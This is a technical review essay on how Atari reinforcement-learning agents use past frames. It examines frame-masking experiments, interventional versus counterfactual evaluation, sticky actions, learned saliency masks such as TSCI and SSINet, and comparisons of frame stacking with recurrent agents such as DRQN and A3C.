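An intervention can change the agent's action, its estimate of future reward, or the reward it actually collects. Beechey and colleagues call these behaviour, predictions and outcomes, and illustrate them with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At one junction the sign points right, but the left-hand route is just as long. Hiding the direction changes how the car drives without changing how far it travels. The sign also shows a distance, which doesn't affect the car's driving but would help someone predict the journey's length.

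Greydanus and colleagues measure how altering the current frame changes an agent's policy output and value estimate. Their agents pass one frame at a time to an LSTM, which feeds both outputs. The researchers blur a small patch of the current frame, leave all earlier frames unchanged, and calculate half the squared change in each output. Their main maps therefore show which parts of the current screen matter while the memory is intact. The agent chooses its actions from the policy output, so the value estimate can change considerably without changing any action. Neither measure gives the effect on the score.

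Measuring the score requires closed-loop evaluation, in which the altered agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the score includes the later effects of each changed action. One bad move can put the paddle out of position for the next shot, and small errors can add up until the agent loses a life. The agent may also recover, so that dozens of changed actions don't lower the score.

The alternative is to replay a fixed trajectory. The experimenter records an episode, feeds the same observations back to the agent with one of them altered, and compares its outputs with the originals. Wang and colleagues did this in two ways, adding noise to a single past frame and shuffling the first few observations. Shuffled frames are all familiar images, so any effect must come from how the memory combines them and cannot come from convolutional layers that are struggling with a noisy picture. The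 team looked at which action had the highest value and at the relative values

$$Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s,a'),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return after action $a$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Subtracting the average removes any change that all the estimates share.

Replay is better than closed-loop play at showing that information lasted in memory. If the agent's output differs 50 steps after the altered frame, and all later frames are unchanged, the difference must have come through the recurrent state. In closed-loop play, the later screens may also differ, so the agent could be responding to the current screen even if its memory retains nothing from the altered frame.

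But replay cannot measure return dependence, because the recorded rewards resulted from the recorded actions. Once the altered agent would have chosen a different action, the rest of the recording no longer matches the game it would be playing.

Shi and colleagues combine features of both when they check their own explanation method. They run the original agent and an altered one from the same initial state of a deterministic game and compare their returns, action probabilities and value estimates over time. This shows when the two games diverge. After that point, differences in the agents' actions reflect everything that has happened so far, including the different screens they have seen.

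### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

Shi and colleagues call their masking experiments counterfactual analysis, but they are interventions in the stricter vocabulary that Déletang and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. An association concerns what tends to occur together in ordinary observation. An intervention concerns what happens when someone forces a variable to take a particular value. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a specific past case if one thing had been different.

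Association and intervention can give very different results. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the type of floor always matched the side with the reward. The agent went left 99.6 per cent of the time when the reward was on the left, but only 53.6 per cent of the time when the researchers placed the reward there regardless of the floor, because it was following the floor.

Averaging the return over new episodes with a mask in place estimates an interventional quantity, the agent's expected score under that mask. A strict counterfactual would be about a single episode, such as what an agent that scored 800 points would have scored in that same episode if frame 10 had been masked.

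To answer this, everything random has to stay the same. Déletang and colleagues write the agent and its environment as fixed functions of a random seed $\omega$:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \quad o_t = O(w_t, \omega), \quad m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega), \quad a_t = A(m_t, \omega).$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world and $m_t$ is the agent's memory. Fixing $\omega$ determines the whole episode, so an experimenter can return to any step, change one thing and rerun the rest. In Atari, the experimenter saves the emulator's state, the frame stack, the recurrent state and the state of every random number generator, then continues from there twice, once with the frame intact and once with it masked.

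The two designs agree on the average effect but not on what they reveal about single episodes. Suppose an agent scores 10 and 20 in two episodes, and would have scored 20 and 10 in the same two with a mask. The average effect is zero, although the mask changed each score by 10 points. Paired runs show this and independent episodes do not. Pairing can also reduce the number of episodes needed, because the variance of the difference is

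$$\mathrm{Var}(G - G') = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(G') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G, G'),$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the returns of the two runs. Shared luck makes the covariance positive, at least until the two games have diverged so far that they have little in common.

Without a simulator, researchers have to infer a game's random events from a recording. *Look Back* (2026) does this for Chrome Dino, a running game with randomly generated obstacles. It trains a model to generate the game's images, treats the obstacles as noise, infers that noise from what happened, and uses it to predict the outcome of other actions. Atari researchers rarely need such a model, since they can rerun the emulator. Rerunning it also lets them check the predicted outcome, which Déletang and colleagues say is impossible for counterfactuals that rest only on a model.

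### Sticky actions

The determinism of the original Atari suite makes exact replay easy, but it can also make a memory test uninformative. A recurrent agent could behave like the Brute and perform a memorised sequence of moves, using its recurrent state as a clock. Masking its frames would then barely affect its score, while clearing its recurrent state would lower the score sharply, and neither result would show whether the agent retains information from past frames. Similarly, Greydanus and colleagues found that a strong Pong agent's policy was sensitive to little besides its own paddle while the ball was approaching. They think the agent had learned a precise series of moves that reliably beat a predictable opponent.

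Repeating episodes also adds no statistical evidence if both the game and the agent's choice of action are deterministic, because every episode is then identical.

The random repeats that exposed the Brute solve both problems by adding randomness throughout the game. Machado and colleagues call them sticky actions. When the agent chooses action $a$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

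where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed last and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. A new action therefore takes effect at once 75 per cent of the time, one emulator image late about 19 per cent of the time, and two images late about 5 per cent of the time. With a frame skip of four, it almost always takes effect before the agent's next decision.

Other methods change only the start of the game, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues found these methods weaker, because everything after the start is still deterministic and an agent that memorises sequences of actions can still do well. In Freeway, a random wait at the start makes no difference. Replacing some actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the game, but in Q*bert a single random jump can throw the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can choose a different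 action before it reaches the edge.

Sticky actions give the agent a slight reason to use information from the past, because the last executed action influences what happens next and the screen may not show it. The unaltered and altered agents should therefore play with the same $\varsigma$. Otherwise, $\Delta$ will mix the effect of the mask with the effect of the stickiness. For a strict counterfactual, the experimenter also has to reuse the sequence of random draws, so that actions stick at the same moments in both runs.

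### Frames generated to change the action

"Counterfactual" has another meaning in research on explaining AI systems. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that shows how to change an input so that the system produces a different output. Finding such an explanation requires searching for a change that would produce a desired result, whereas a masking test makes a chosen change and measures its effect.

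Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied this idea to Atari. For example, given a frame in which the agent moves right, their network generates a similar frame in which the agent would shoot instead. They say they do not address the long-term effects of following a policy, so their method does not estimate the return.

The generated frames do not always work. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a Ms. Pac-Man example where Olson and colleagues' method removed Ms. Pac-Man herself from the screen. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler and colleagues measured how often a generated frame made the agent choose the intended action. Their own method succeeded in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for Olson and colleagues' method.

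Huber and colleagues generate single colour frames, as a player sees them, because they want explanations that people can understand. Their agents receive stacks of four frames, so they test a generated frame by copying it four times to fill the stack. The agent then receives a scene in which nothing has moved. Such an explanation may show that a ghost's position matters to the agent, but not whether the agent uses the ghost's earlier positions. To test that, the method would have to generate a whole stack, with an older frame altered and the current one unchanged.

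## Masking frames in a trained recurrent agent

Shi and colleagues tested how a trained recurrent agent's return depends on the frames in its four-frame stack by blacking out some of them while it played. They tried eight combinations of frames and compared the average return for each with the unaltered agent's. They also trained a separate network, the temporal-spatial causal interpretation (TSCI) model, to highlight the parts of the input that the agent's behaviour depends on, and used its maps to explain the returns.

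The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Its network has convolutional layers, a GRU and two fully connected layers, and outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. Shi and colleagues masked the stack of frames but not the recurrent state.

### From Granger causality to a usable bound

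The TSCI model is based on Granger causality, an idea from economics. One time series Granger-causes another if knowing the past of the first improves predictions of the second. Shi and colleagues treat the agent as the predictor and its input as a set of features, such as a car or the edge of a road. They count a feature as a cause of the agent's actions if the agent chooses better actions with it than without it.

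Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $a_t(S)$ and $v_t(S)$ be the agent's action probabilities and value estimate when it receives only the features in $S$. If $a_t^*$ is the optimal action and $v_t^*$ the optimal value, the agent's error is

$$\varepsilon_t(S) = d\big(a_t^*, a_t(S)\big) + \alpha\,\big|v_t^* - v_t(S)\big|,$$

where $d$ is a distance between two outputs and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The contribution of the features in $S$ is the error that removing them adds over an episode, with later steps discounted:

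$$C(S) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \big[\varepsilon_t(F \setminus S) - \varepsilon_t(F)\big].$$

If $C(S)$ is positive, $S$ contains at least one cause.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the optimal action at each step of an Atari game. Shi and colleagues eliminate it with the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour:

$$d\big(a_t^*, a_t(S)\big) \le d\big(a_t^*, a_t(F)\big) + d\big(a_t(F), a_t(S)\big).$$

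Moving the first term on the right to the left, and doing the same for the values, gives

$$\varepsilon_t(S) - \varepsilon_t(F) \le d\big(a_t(S), a_t(F)\big) + \alpha\,\big|v_t(S) - v_t(F)\big|.$$

The right-hand side contains only the agent's outputs, given all the features and given only those in $S$. If it is zero at every step, removing the other features cannot have made the agent worse. The argument requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. For Atari's discrete actions, the team uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

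Requiring the bound to be zero is stricter than the definition. Suppose the best action is always to go up, and the agent goes up with probability 0.7, or 0.9 if some distracting feature is missing. Removing the feature cuts the error from 0.3 to 0.1, so by the definition the feature is not a cause of the agent's actions. But the bound is 0.2, so the TSCI model has to keep the feature. In practice, the model has to keep whatever affects the agent's behaviour, whether it helps or hurts. This seems more useful for explaining a trained agent, since the definition would leave out features that make the agent perform worse.

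The definition also treats a feature as the whole series of its past and present values, so removing a car means removing it from every frame. This can identify the car as a cause, but it cannot separate the effect of the car's current position from the effect of its position three frames ago.

### Learning which pixels to keep

Atari frames do not come divided into features, and an object moves from one frame to the next, so the TSCI model works with pixels. A mask network $g$ gives pixels values between 0 and 1, and multiplying the stack $s_t$ by the mask darkens everything with a low value. Shi and colleagues train the network to minimise

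$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Big[ d\big(\pi(s_t \odot g(s_t)), \pi(s_t)\big) + \alpha\,\big|v(s_t \odot g(s_t)) - v(s_t)\big| \Big] - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big\|1 - g(s_t)\big\|_1.$$

The first sum is the bound, which is small when the agent behaves the same with and without the mask. The second sum measures how much the mask darkens, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the second sum, the network could match the agent's behavior perfectly by keeping every pixel.

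The mask network is a U-Net, which compresses an image and then expands it into a detailed map. The compressing half is a frozen copy of the agent's convolutional layers, so training changes only the expanding half. It is trained on 10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps each. At the usual frame skip of four, 64 steps last a little over four seconds, which is short for a method meant to explain long-term behaviour.

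*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced SSINet to explain agents that had no recurrent state. SSINet learned from 50,000 separate state-action pairs. It applied a single mask to the whole stack of frames, so it could not show that one frame mattered more than another. The newer TSCI model produces maps that differ between frames and treats a whole episode as one training example.

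The mask network has no recurrent state, so its map depends only on the four frames in the stack. Two identical stacks get the same map even if the agent's GRU contains different information each time. The maps therefore cannot show when the GRU makes an older frame unnecessary.

The reward for darkening can also hide frames that the agent uses. If two frames contain the same information, the network can often match the agent's behaviour by keeping one and darkening the other. Shi and colleagues warn that their maps show only relative importance and that the two oldest frames may matter even where they look faint. How faint they look depends on $\beta$. With SSINet, raising the equivalent coefficient gradually narrowed the highlighted regions on a road to the inner sides of the lane markings.

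### How well the learned masks work

In a driving example, the TSCI model highlights the other cars most strongly in the two newest frames and progressively less in older ones. To compare the model with other highlighting methods, Shi and colleagues trained policies that saw only the pixels each method picked out. The table shows the policies' average returns over five training runs.

| Game | TSCI | SARFA | Blur perturbation | Gradient |
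|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enduro | 2,903 | 2,369 | 1,741 | 819 |
| Seaquest | 2,517 | 2,085 | 1,830 | 836 |

SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) also alters the input and measures the change in the agent's output. The blur method comes from Greydanus and colleagues. The gradient method calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

This test retrains an agent on the pixels each method selects, to compare how much useful information they contain. A policy scored 23 per cent more with the TSCI model's pixels than with SARFA's in Enduro, and 21 per cent more in Seaquest. But a new policy may use those pixels differently from the agent that the masks were meant to explain. The scores also don't measure how much the older frames contributed, because a method could do better just by locating objects more precisely.

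The last two columns also seem to come from the earlier work. In 2020, Shi and colleagues reported scores of 1,741.10 and 819.92 for the same two methods in Enduro, and 1,830.00 and 836.00 in Seaquest. The columns give the same numbers without the decimals. SSINet scored 2,755 and 2,357 in the two games. If the conditions were comparable, the TSCI model improved on SSINet by only 5 and 7 per cent.

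A second evaluation tested the original agent in closed-loop play. The team compared the TSCI objective with two alternatives that learn from single steps: CXPlain, which also builds on Granger causality, and imitation of the agent's actions. Over seven episodes, the agent lost no return under any of the three kinds of mask, but its action probabilities and value estimates stayed closest to the unmasked agent's with the TSCI masks.

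### Blacking out slots of the stack

In the main experiment, Shi and colleagues blacked out part of the picture in selected slots. They tested a fixed agent with closed-loop evaluation. Each scheme's name lists the masked slots, numbered from 1 for the oldest frame to 4 for the newest.

The table gives their description of the results. Its third column adds how old the newest untouched frame is, counted in the agent's steps.

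| Scheme | Untouched slots | Age of newest untouched frame | Effect on average return |
|---|---|---:|---|
| "1" | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | No obvious drop |
| "2" | 1, 3, 4 | 0 | No obvious drop |
| "3" | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | No obvious drop |
| "123" | 4 | 0 | No dramatic collapse |
| "4" | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Larger drop than for "1", "2" or "3" |
| "34" | 1, 2 | 2 | Obvious drop, larger than for "4" |
| "234" | 1 | 3 | Close to collapse |
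| "1234" | None | – | Close to collapse, lowest of all |

Shi and colleagues conclude that older frames matter less to the current decision, because masking the newest frame lowers the score more than masking any single older one. They also conclude that the agent needs both the newest frame and temporal dependence, their term for the connection between successive views of the same object. Losing either one lowers the score to some degree, while losing both, as in "234", is likely to make it collapse.

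The first conclusion holds for masks on single slots. It doesn't mean the agent could do without all its older frames, because each older frame also enters the stack unmasked at other steps, and the remaining slots usually show nearly the same scene.

The second conclusion is less secure, because masking the newest slots also delays the agent's view of the game. Scores fall from scheme "4" to "34" to "234", as the newest unmasked frame gets older, but one would expect this decline from slower reactions alone. Scores do not collapse under any scheme that leaves the newest frame unmasked.

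Delay and the loss of motion increase together in this sequence, so it cannot separate their effects. The eight schemes and the unmasked agent cover nine of the sixteen possible combinations, and some of the other seven would help. Schemes "123", "124", "134" and "234" each leave one frame untouched, which is zero, one, two and three steps old respectively. Shi and colleagues ran only "123" and "234". If the score fell steadily across all four, that would show the effect of delay, since equally little motion is visible in each stack. Another control would give the agent a complete stack of four frames, delayed by three steps. This changes the frames' age but keeps the connection between them, so if the score collapsed there too, the result for "234" could be explained without a loss of temporal dependence.

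### Whether the GRU could have filled the gap

Scheme "123" is the most informative test of how the agent uses the past, since it hides part of every older frame without delaying the current one. Shi and colleagues say that it also destroys temporal dependence, and that the score survives because the newest frame matters most for the decision. This would be a good explanation if the agent could access the past only through the stack, but there is another possible explanation for an agent with a GRU, which can also carry past information in its hidden state.

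Every frame is unmasked when it enters slot 4, so the GRU could supply the motion that the stack no longer shows. The same is true of "234", where each frame appears unmasked in slot 1, three steps late. Only "1234" can keep the hidden content out of the recurrent state completely, provided that the black regions cover the same objects in every slot.

It is unclear whether this GRU does anything similar. The agent trained with four frames, so its convolutional layers could detect motion, and there was little need for it to learn to detect motion again in its recurrent state. The team's agents that trained with a GRU and only the current frame performed badly, which suggests that learning to extract motion this way is hard.

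Other recurrent agents do rely on their memory for velocity. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) gave an agent with an LSTM one frame at a time and an agent without one four. Greydanus and colleagues, whose LSTM agents also received single frames, shrank the memory cell by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, while the pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. They consider this preliminary because the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The result shows what a recurrent state can contribute, but their agents had no other source of velocity, so it doesn't show what that state does for an agent that also receives stacked frames.

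A direct test would need four scores: with the full stack and with "123", each with the recurrent state intact and with the state cleared at every step. The useful quantity is

$$\big[J_{123} - J_{123,\,\text{cleared}}\big] - \big[J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{full, cleared}}\big].$$

A clearly positive result would mean that the agent depends more on its GRU when the older frames are masked, as expected if the GRU is replacing the information from those frames. A result near zero would favour Shi and colleagues' explanation. They did not report this comparison, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

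### Whether the lost background explains the drop

The black regions covered background as well as objects. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the loss of features that connect one frame with the next. They argue that the missing background cannot explain the scores, because the agent scored at least as well when the learned TSCI masks removed the background.

A learned mask and a black region affect the agent's input differently, though the comparison assumes they are equivalent. The learned mask comes from a search for pixels that can be darkened without changing the agent's behaviour. We should therefore expect the agent to cope well with it, and this is weak evidence that the agent would cope with blacking out a region that wasn't chosen that way. The learned mask is also soft. A background pixel with a mask value of 0.2 keeps a fifth of its brightness, so faint shapes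 remain, whereas a black region removes them and may add a sharp edge.

Shi and colleagues had raised this problem themselves in the paper that introduced SSINet, where they criticised methods that cover part of an image with a constant colour because doing so "introduces undesirable information". They also had to brighten every pixel slightly in Tennis before their method would work, because an important object in that game is black and multiplying by a mask could not hide it. In such a game, a black region might resemble an object.

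A difference between the frames may matter even more. Suppose that a convolutional filter detects motion by subtracting one frame from the next, and that a background pixel has a brightness of 0.5 in both. The filter's output there is zero. If a learned mask darkens the pixel to 0.1 in both frames, the output is still zero. If an experimenter blacks out the pixel in the newest frame only, the output becomes

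$$0 - 0.5 = -0.5,$$

as if something had just moved. Losing the background from every frame could thus be harmless while losing it from one frame disrupts the agent's detection of motion.

The results give some reason to think this effect is limited. Schemes "2" and "3" also create mismatches between neighbouring frames, but neither caused an obvious drop in score. Scheme "1234" creates no mismatch if the black regions coincide, yet its score was the lowest. Side effects of the masks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although they could account for part of the drop in "4" or "34", where the mismatch involves the frames the agent depends on most.

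Even if the background played no part, the drop might not come from temporal dependence. Masking slot 4 hides where objects are now as well as how they are moving, and losing their current positions would also hurt an agent that used no past information.

As a control, the experimenter could black out background-only regions of the same size and shape in the same slots. If the score stayed the same, the hidden objects would be responsible for the original drop. Comparing soft and black masks over the same regions would show how much the sharp edges matter.

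### How the highlighted regions shift

To explain why some schemes do so little damage, Shi and colleagues trained a separate TSCI model for each one, again without changing the agent. With slot 3 or slot 4 masked, the new map highlights the earlier frames more strongly than the full-stack map does. With "34", the highlighting moves towards the two oldest frames. With "234" and "1234", the model no longer identifies a clear set of relevant objects. Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent partly recovers temporal dependence from the frames still visible, and that it collapses when too little is left.

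But part of this shift would occur even if the agent recovered nothing. A black pixel has the value zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any mask value. The mask network can therefore darken the region without affecting the agent's outputs, and its objective rewards it for doing so. The mask can then attribute the agent's behavior, good or bad, only to the remaining pixels. A brighter older frame shows that the agent's outputs under the mask depend on that frame, but not that the agent extracts the same motion information from it as before.

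Scores would be better evidence of recovery. If the agent falls back on frame 2 when frame 3 is missing, masking both should cost much more than the two separate losses added together:

$$\Delta(\text{“23”}) > \Delta(\text{“2”}) + \Delta(\text{“3”}).$$

Scheme "23" is one of the seven missing combinations. Because it leaves the newest frame untouched, it would also avoid the problem of delay.

Such maps may also be imprecise. Pham and Cangelosi point out that overlapping convolutions can register one object in several places, and that enlarging a coarse map to screen size can shift a highlighted spot away from its object. Their criticism applies generally to explanations that rely on convolutional networks, and they did not measure the shift in TSCI maps. It would matter most for small objects such as the ball in Pong, which may move only a few pixels between frames.

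### Later criticism and use

Researchers already disputed the value of highlighting methods when the TSCI paper appeared. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2020 conference paper, used interventions in Atari games to test claims that researchers had based on three kinds of saliency map, which mark the pixels that matter to an agent. It concluded that such maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour. Shi and colleagues object that its method does not work for recurrent agents, and that it judges maps by whether they agree with human inspection, when the aim is to find what the agent relies on. Yet their own masking experiment follows the procedure that the earlier paper recommends. They used their maps to form the hypothesis that older frames matter less, then tested it by masking those frames.

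Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a more specific criticism in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Shi and two others worked on both this paper and the TSCI paper. They argue that a mask trained to preserve an agent's actions will also highlight things that make no difference to its reward. Their main evidence comes from Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent has to keep to the right-hand lane. SSINet highlighted the white line on each side of the road and the yellow line in the middle. The researchers then removed one line at a time. The agent's return, averaged over 100 random seeds, hardly changed without the yellow line, dropped slightly without the left white line and fell sharply without the right one.

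They think the yellow line helps the mask network reproduce the exact steering angle, although a slightly different angle would earn the same reward. When they added two more yellow lines to the road, the masked agent's actions matched the original ones more closely. They also trained a new agent on a road without a yellow line, and SSINet still highlighted the line when used to explain that agent. They take this as proof that the highlighting is irrelevant. That conclusion goes a little too far, because an agent that has never seen a yellow line may still steer differently when one appears.

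Yang and colleagues mention the TSCI model as a related method but do not test it. Their argument should also apply to TSCI, since its objective also preserves actions, along with value estimates. An older frame could be bright in a TSCI map because it helps to reproduce the precise probability of moving left, even if small changes in that probability never affect the score. The maps are therefore evidence that the agent's actions depend on older frames, but the evidence that its return depends on them comes from the masking experiment.

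*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar aim but uses a different method from the masking test. It measures how strongly parts of the state influence an agent's actions and how that influence changes over time. Shi and colleagues published their study in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2022. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the frame-masking experiment and no paper that directly criticises its schemes. Code for the earlier model is public in shiwj16's repository *SSINet*, but there seems to be no public code for the masking schemes.

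## Training agents with less access to the past

Retraining agents with fewer frames or a shorter memory shows how well a learning algorithm can do with that much history, but it doesn't show what history an existing agent uses.

A lower score can mean two things. Let $J^*(k)$ be the return of the best policy that a given type of network could carry out with a stack of $k$ frames, and let $L(k)$ be the amount by which training falls short of it. The difference between training with four frames and training with one is then

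$$J(4) - J(1) = \big[J^*(4) - J^*(1)\big] + \big[L(1) - L(4)\big].$$

The first bracket is the value of the missing information, and the second is how much harder the task is to learn without the extra frames. The first bracket can be large for a feedforward agent, because a single frame rarely shows velocity. A recurrent agent receives every frame regardless of stack size, because each frame is the newest at some step. If its recurrent state can hold enough information, the first bracket is close to zero, and a drop in score comes from a failure to learn.

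### Five agents with different inputs

Shi and colleagues used this kind of test to see whether a recurrent agent still needs a frame stack. They trained five agents, with five runs each. One had a feedforward network and the usual stack, while the other four had a GRU and received one, two, three or four frames at a time. The GRU agent with a single frame did badly, and scores rose as the stack grew to four frames. The feedforward agent did almost as well as the GRU agent with four frames. Shi and colleagues conclude that recurrence alone is not enough for good performance from images, and that frame stacking is generally necessary.

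They also trained their TSCI model on the recurrent agents. For the single-frame agent, it highlighted the current frame and almost nothing in earlier ones. It even gave more weight to the background in the current frame than to the lane lines in previous frames. For the other agents, it highlighted objects across the frames within one stack. This suggests the GRU did not learn to connect frames that arrived at different steps, but it does not show why.

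Shi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that GRUs lose information, which harms an agent's decisions more than it harms language processing because those decisions depend heavily on how successive images relate. The second is that the agent has to learn how to compress images while also learning which actions earned its rewards. Sparse rewards may be too weak a signal for the agent to learn what to store, so it may need an additional training task that does not depend on reward.

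In terms of the equation, the first explanation is that even the best GRU could not hold what the agent needs, and the second is that a good GRU exists but training does not find it. The first seems less likely for simple motion, because the network can work out a ball's velocity by keeping its last position for one step, which takes very little capacity. The masking experiment is also weak evidence for the second, since the four-frame agent's score did not collapse when only its newest frame was fully visible.

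A sixth agent, with a feedforward network and a single frame as input, would have helped show what the GRU contributed to the single-frame GRU agent. Equal scores would have meant that the GRU added nothing, while a much lower score for the feedforward agent would have meant that the GRU recovered part of the missing history.

### A single-frame agent that matched DQN

Six years earlier, Hausknecht and Stone had got a different result. They replaced DQN's first fully connected layer with an LSTM, gave the network one frame at a time, and called it the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). They trained it and their own version of DQN for 10 million iterations on nine ordinary Atari games. They then blanked each frame with probability 0.5, added Pong, and trained new agents on these flickering games. The table shows the average scores.

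| Game | DRQN, normal | DQN, normal | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
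| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

On the normal games, DRQN did about as well as DQN overall, but results varied widely from game to game. It scored more than five times as much as DQN in Frostbite and did significantly better in Double Dunk, but scored less than half as much in Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking frames but has no systematic advantage.

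This is hard to reconcile with the claim that recurrent agents generally need a stack. But the single-frame agent performed much worse in Beam Rider, so a researcher who tested only that game might have reached the same conclusion as Shi and colleagues.

### Flickering Pong

Flickering Pong was the clearest success for recurrence. DRQN regularly scored more than 10 points out of a possible 21. DQN did better with ten frames than with four, but still struggled to reach a positive score.

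Missing information explains only part of this. An agent needs at least two visible frames to work out the ball's velocity. A four-frame stack contains fewer than two with probability 5/16, or about 31 per cent, so a four-frame DQN often lacks the information to determine which way the ball is moving. With ten frames, the probability falls to 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent. The ten-frame DQN therefore nearly always had the information it needed, and it had as much history as DRQN, which trained on ten-step sequences, but it did not learn to use that history as well as DRQN did. This resembles the problem Shi and colleagues found in a recurrent network, which failed to extract motion from frames it had received.

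Hausknecht and Stone also examined what the LSTM had learned. Some of its units responded to events that no single frame can show, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing the ball. They then recorded the network's activations during ten flickering games and replayed the same games through it with every frame visible. During blank frames, DRQN's activations stayed much closer to those from the fully visible run than the ten-frame DQN's did. But DRQN's activations were roughly as far from those of the fully visible run as from its own at the last visible frame, so the LSTM had neither fully inferred what was happening on the hidden screen nor simply kept its last view.

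### Changing the flicker after training

In two further experiments, Hausknecht and Stone changed how often the screen was visible but did not retrain the agents, and they used closed-loop evaluation.

The first experiment varied the probability of a blank frame for agents already trained on Flickering Pong. DRQN's score kept rising as more frames became visible, and it played almost perfectly when none were blank. The ten-frame DQN did best near the level of flicker it had trained with, and its score fell when fewer frames were blank.

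DQN scored worse with more information, which would be strange if the score depended only on what the agent can observe. A likely reason is that stacks with no blank frames were out of distribution. With a blanking probability of 0.5, all ten frames are visible in only one stack in 1,024. DRQN receives one frame at a time, and its training included many clear frames and many blank ones, so only the sequence of clear frames was unusual.

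The second experiment reversed the setup by testing agents trained on the nine normal games with a flickering screen. Both types of agent lost a large part of their scores, but DRQN kept a higher percentage at every level of flicker. Some of this advantage may again come from the form of the input, because a blank frame stays in a stack for several steps, whereas DRQN receives it once. DRQN's greater robustness to missing frames does not measure how much useful history it had stored.

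### Single-frame agents trained with A3C

Other recurrent agents have learned to play well from single frames with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). This algorithm trains a policy and a value estimate together on many parallel copies of a game. Greydanus and colleagues used it to train agents with a 256-unit LSTM for 40 million frames. The agents far exceeded human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and the Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. The study also covered Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, but its agents did not do as well in those games.

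These results show that a recurrent agent that sees one frame at a time can score highly, but they don't include agents given stacked frames for comparison. They are also weaker evidence of memory than they appear, because the Pong agent seems to have exploited a predictable opponent.

Duarte, Lau and colleagues (2023) give another reason for caution in *LSTM, ConvLSTM, MDN-RNN and GridLSTM Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained single-frame LSTM agents for at least 16.8 million frames with a synchronous version of A3C, and the agents reached a median score of 6,205 in River Raid. When they later withheld the memory from the policy, the score fell by only 2.6 per cent. An agent that plays well without a frame stack may therefore be using its memory instead, or it may have found a way to play that hardly needs the past.

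*Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2020) varied the time between observations instead of the size of the stack. It trained A3C agents with a 512-unit LSTM on Pong, using frame skips of 0, 4, 16 and 32, with five runs for each. At the standard skip of four, the LSTM agents learned to play perfectly.

Without frame skipping, a game can last 9,000 steps, so the agent has to carry information through many more updates to cover the same stretch of play. With a skip of 32, the agent sees the screen about every half second, and the ball may bounce between observations. Le and colleagues' memory design learned only slightly faster than the LSTM at the standard skip, but its advantage was clearer at these two settings. Even within one game, whether an LSTM is good enough can therefore depend on how often the agent sees the screen.

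### What could reconcile the results

The choice of algorithm does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used PPO, while Hausknecht and Stone used Q-learning, but A3C is a close relative of PPO and it worked with single frames. Using PPO with an LSTM and no stacked frames is also common enough that CleanRL, a reinforcement learning code library, includes a program that does this for Atari. The type of memory is harder to rule out, because the successful single-frame agents all had LSTMs and the unsuccessful one had a GRU.

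Training length probably matters more. An agent with a stack can detect motion with its convolutional layers from the first update, whereas a single-frame agent has to learn what to store and how to use it before its memory helps. Its score may stay low for a long time and then rise. In Frostbite, DRQN's score jumped after about 12,000 episodes, when it learned to get past the first level reliably. In River Raid, Duarte and colleagues' agents all went through an early plateau, which lasted longer for the LSTM agent than for some others. If a comparison stopped during such a plateau, the agent would appear to need a stack when it only needed more training.

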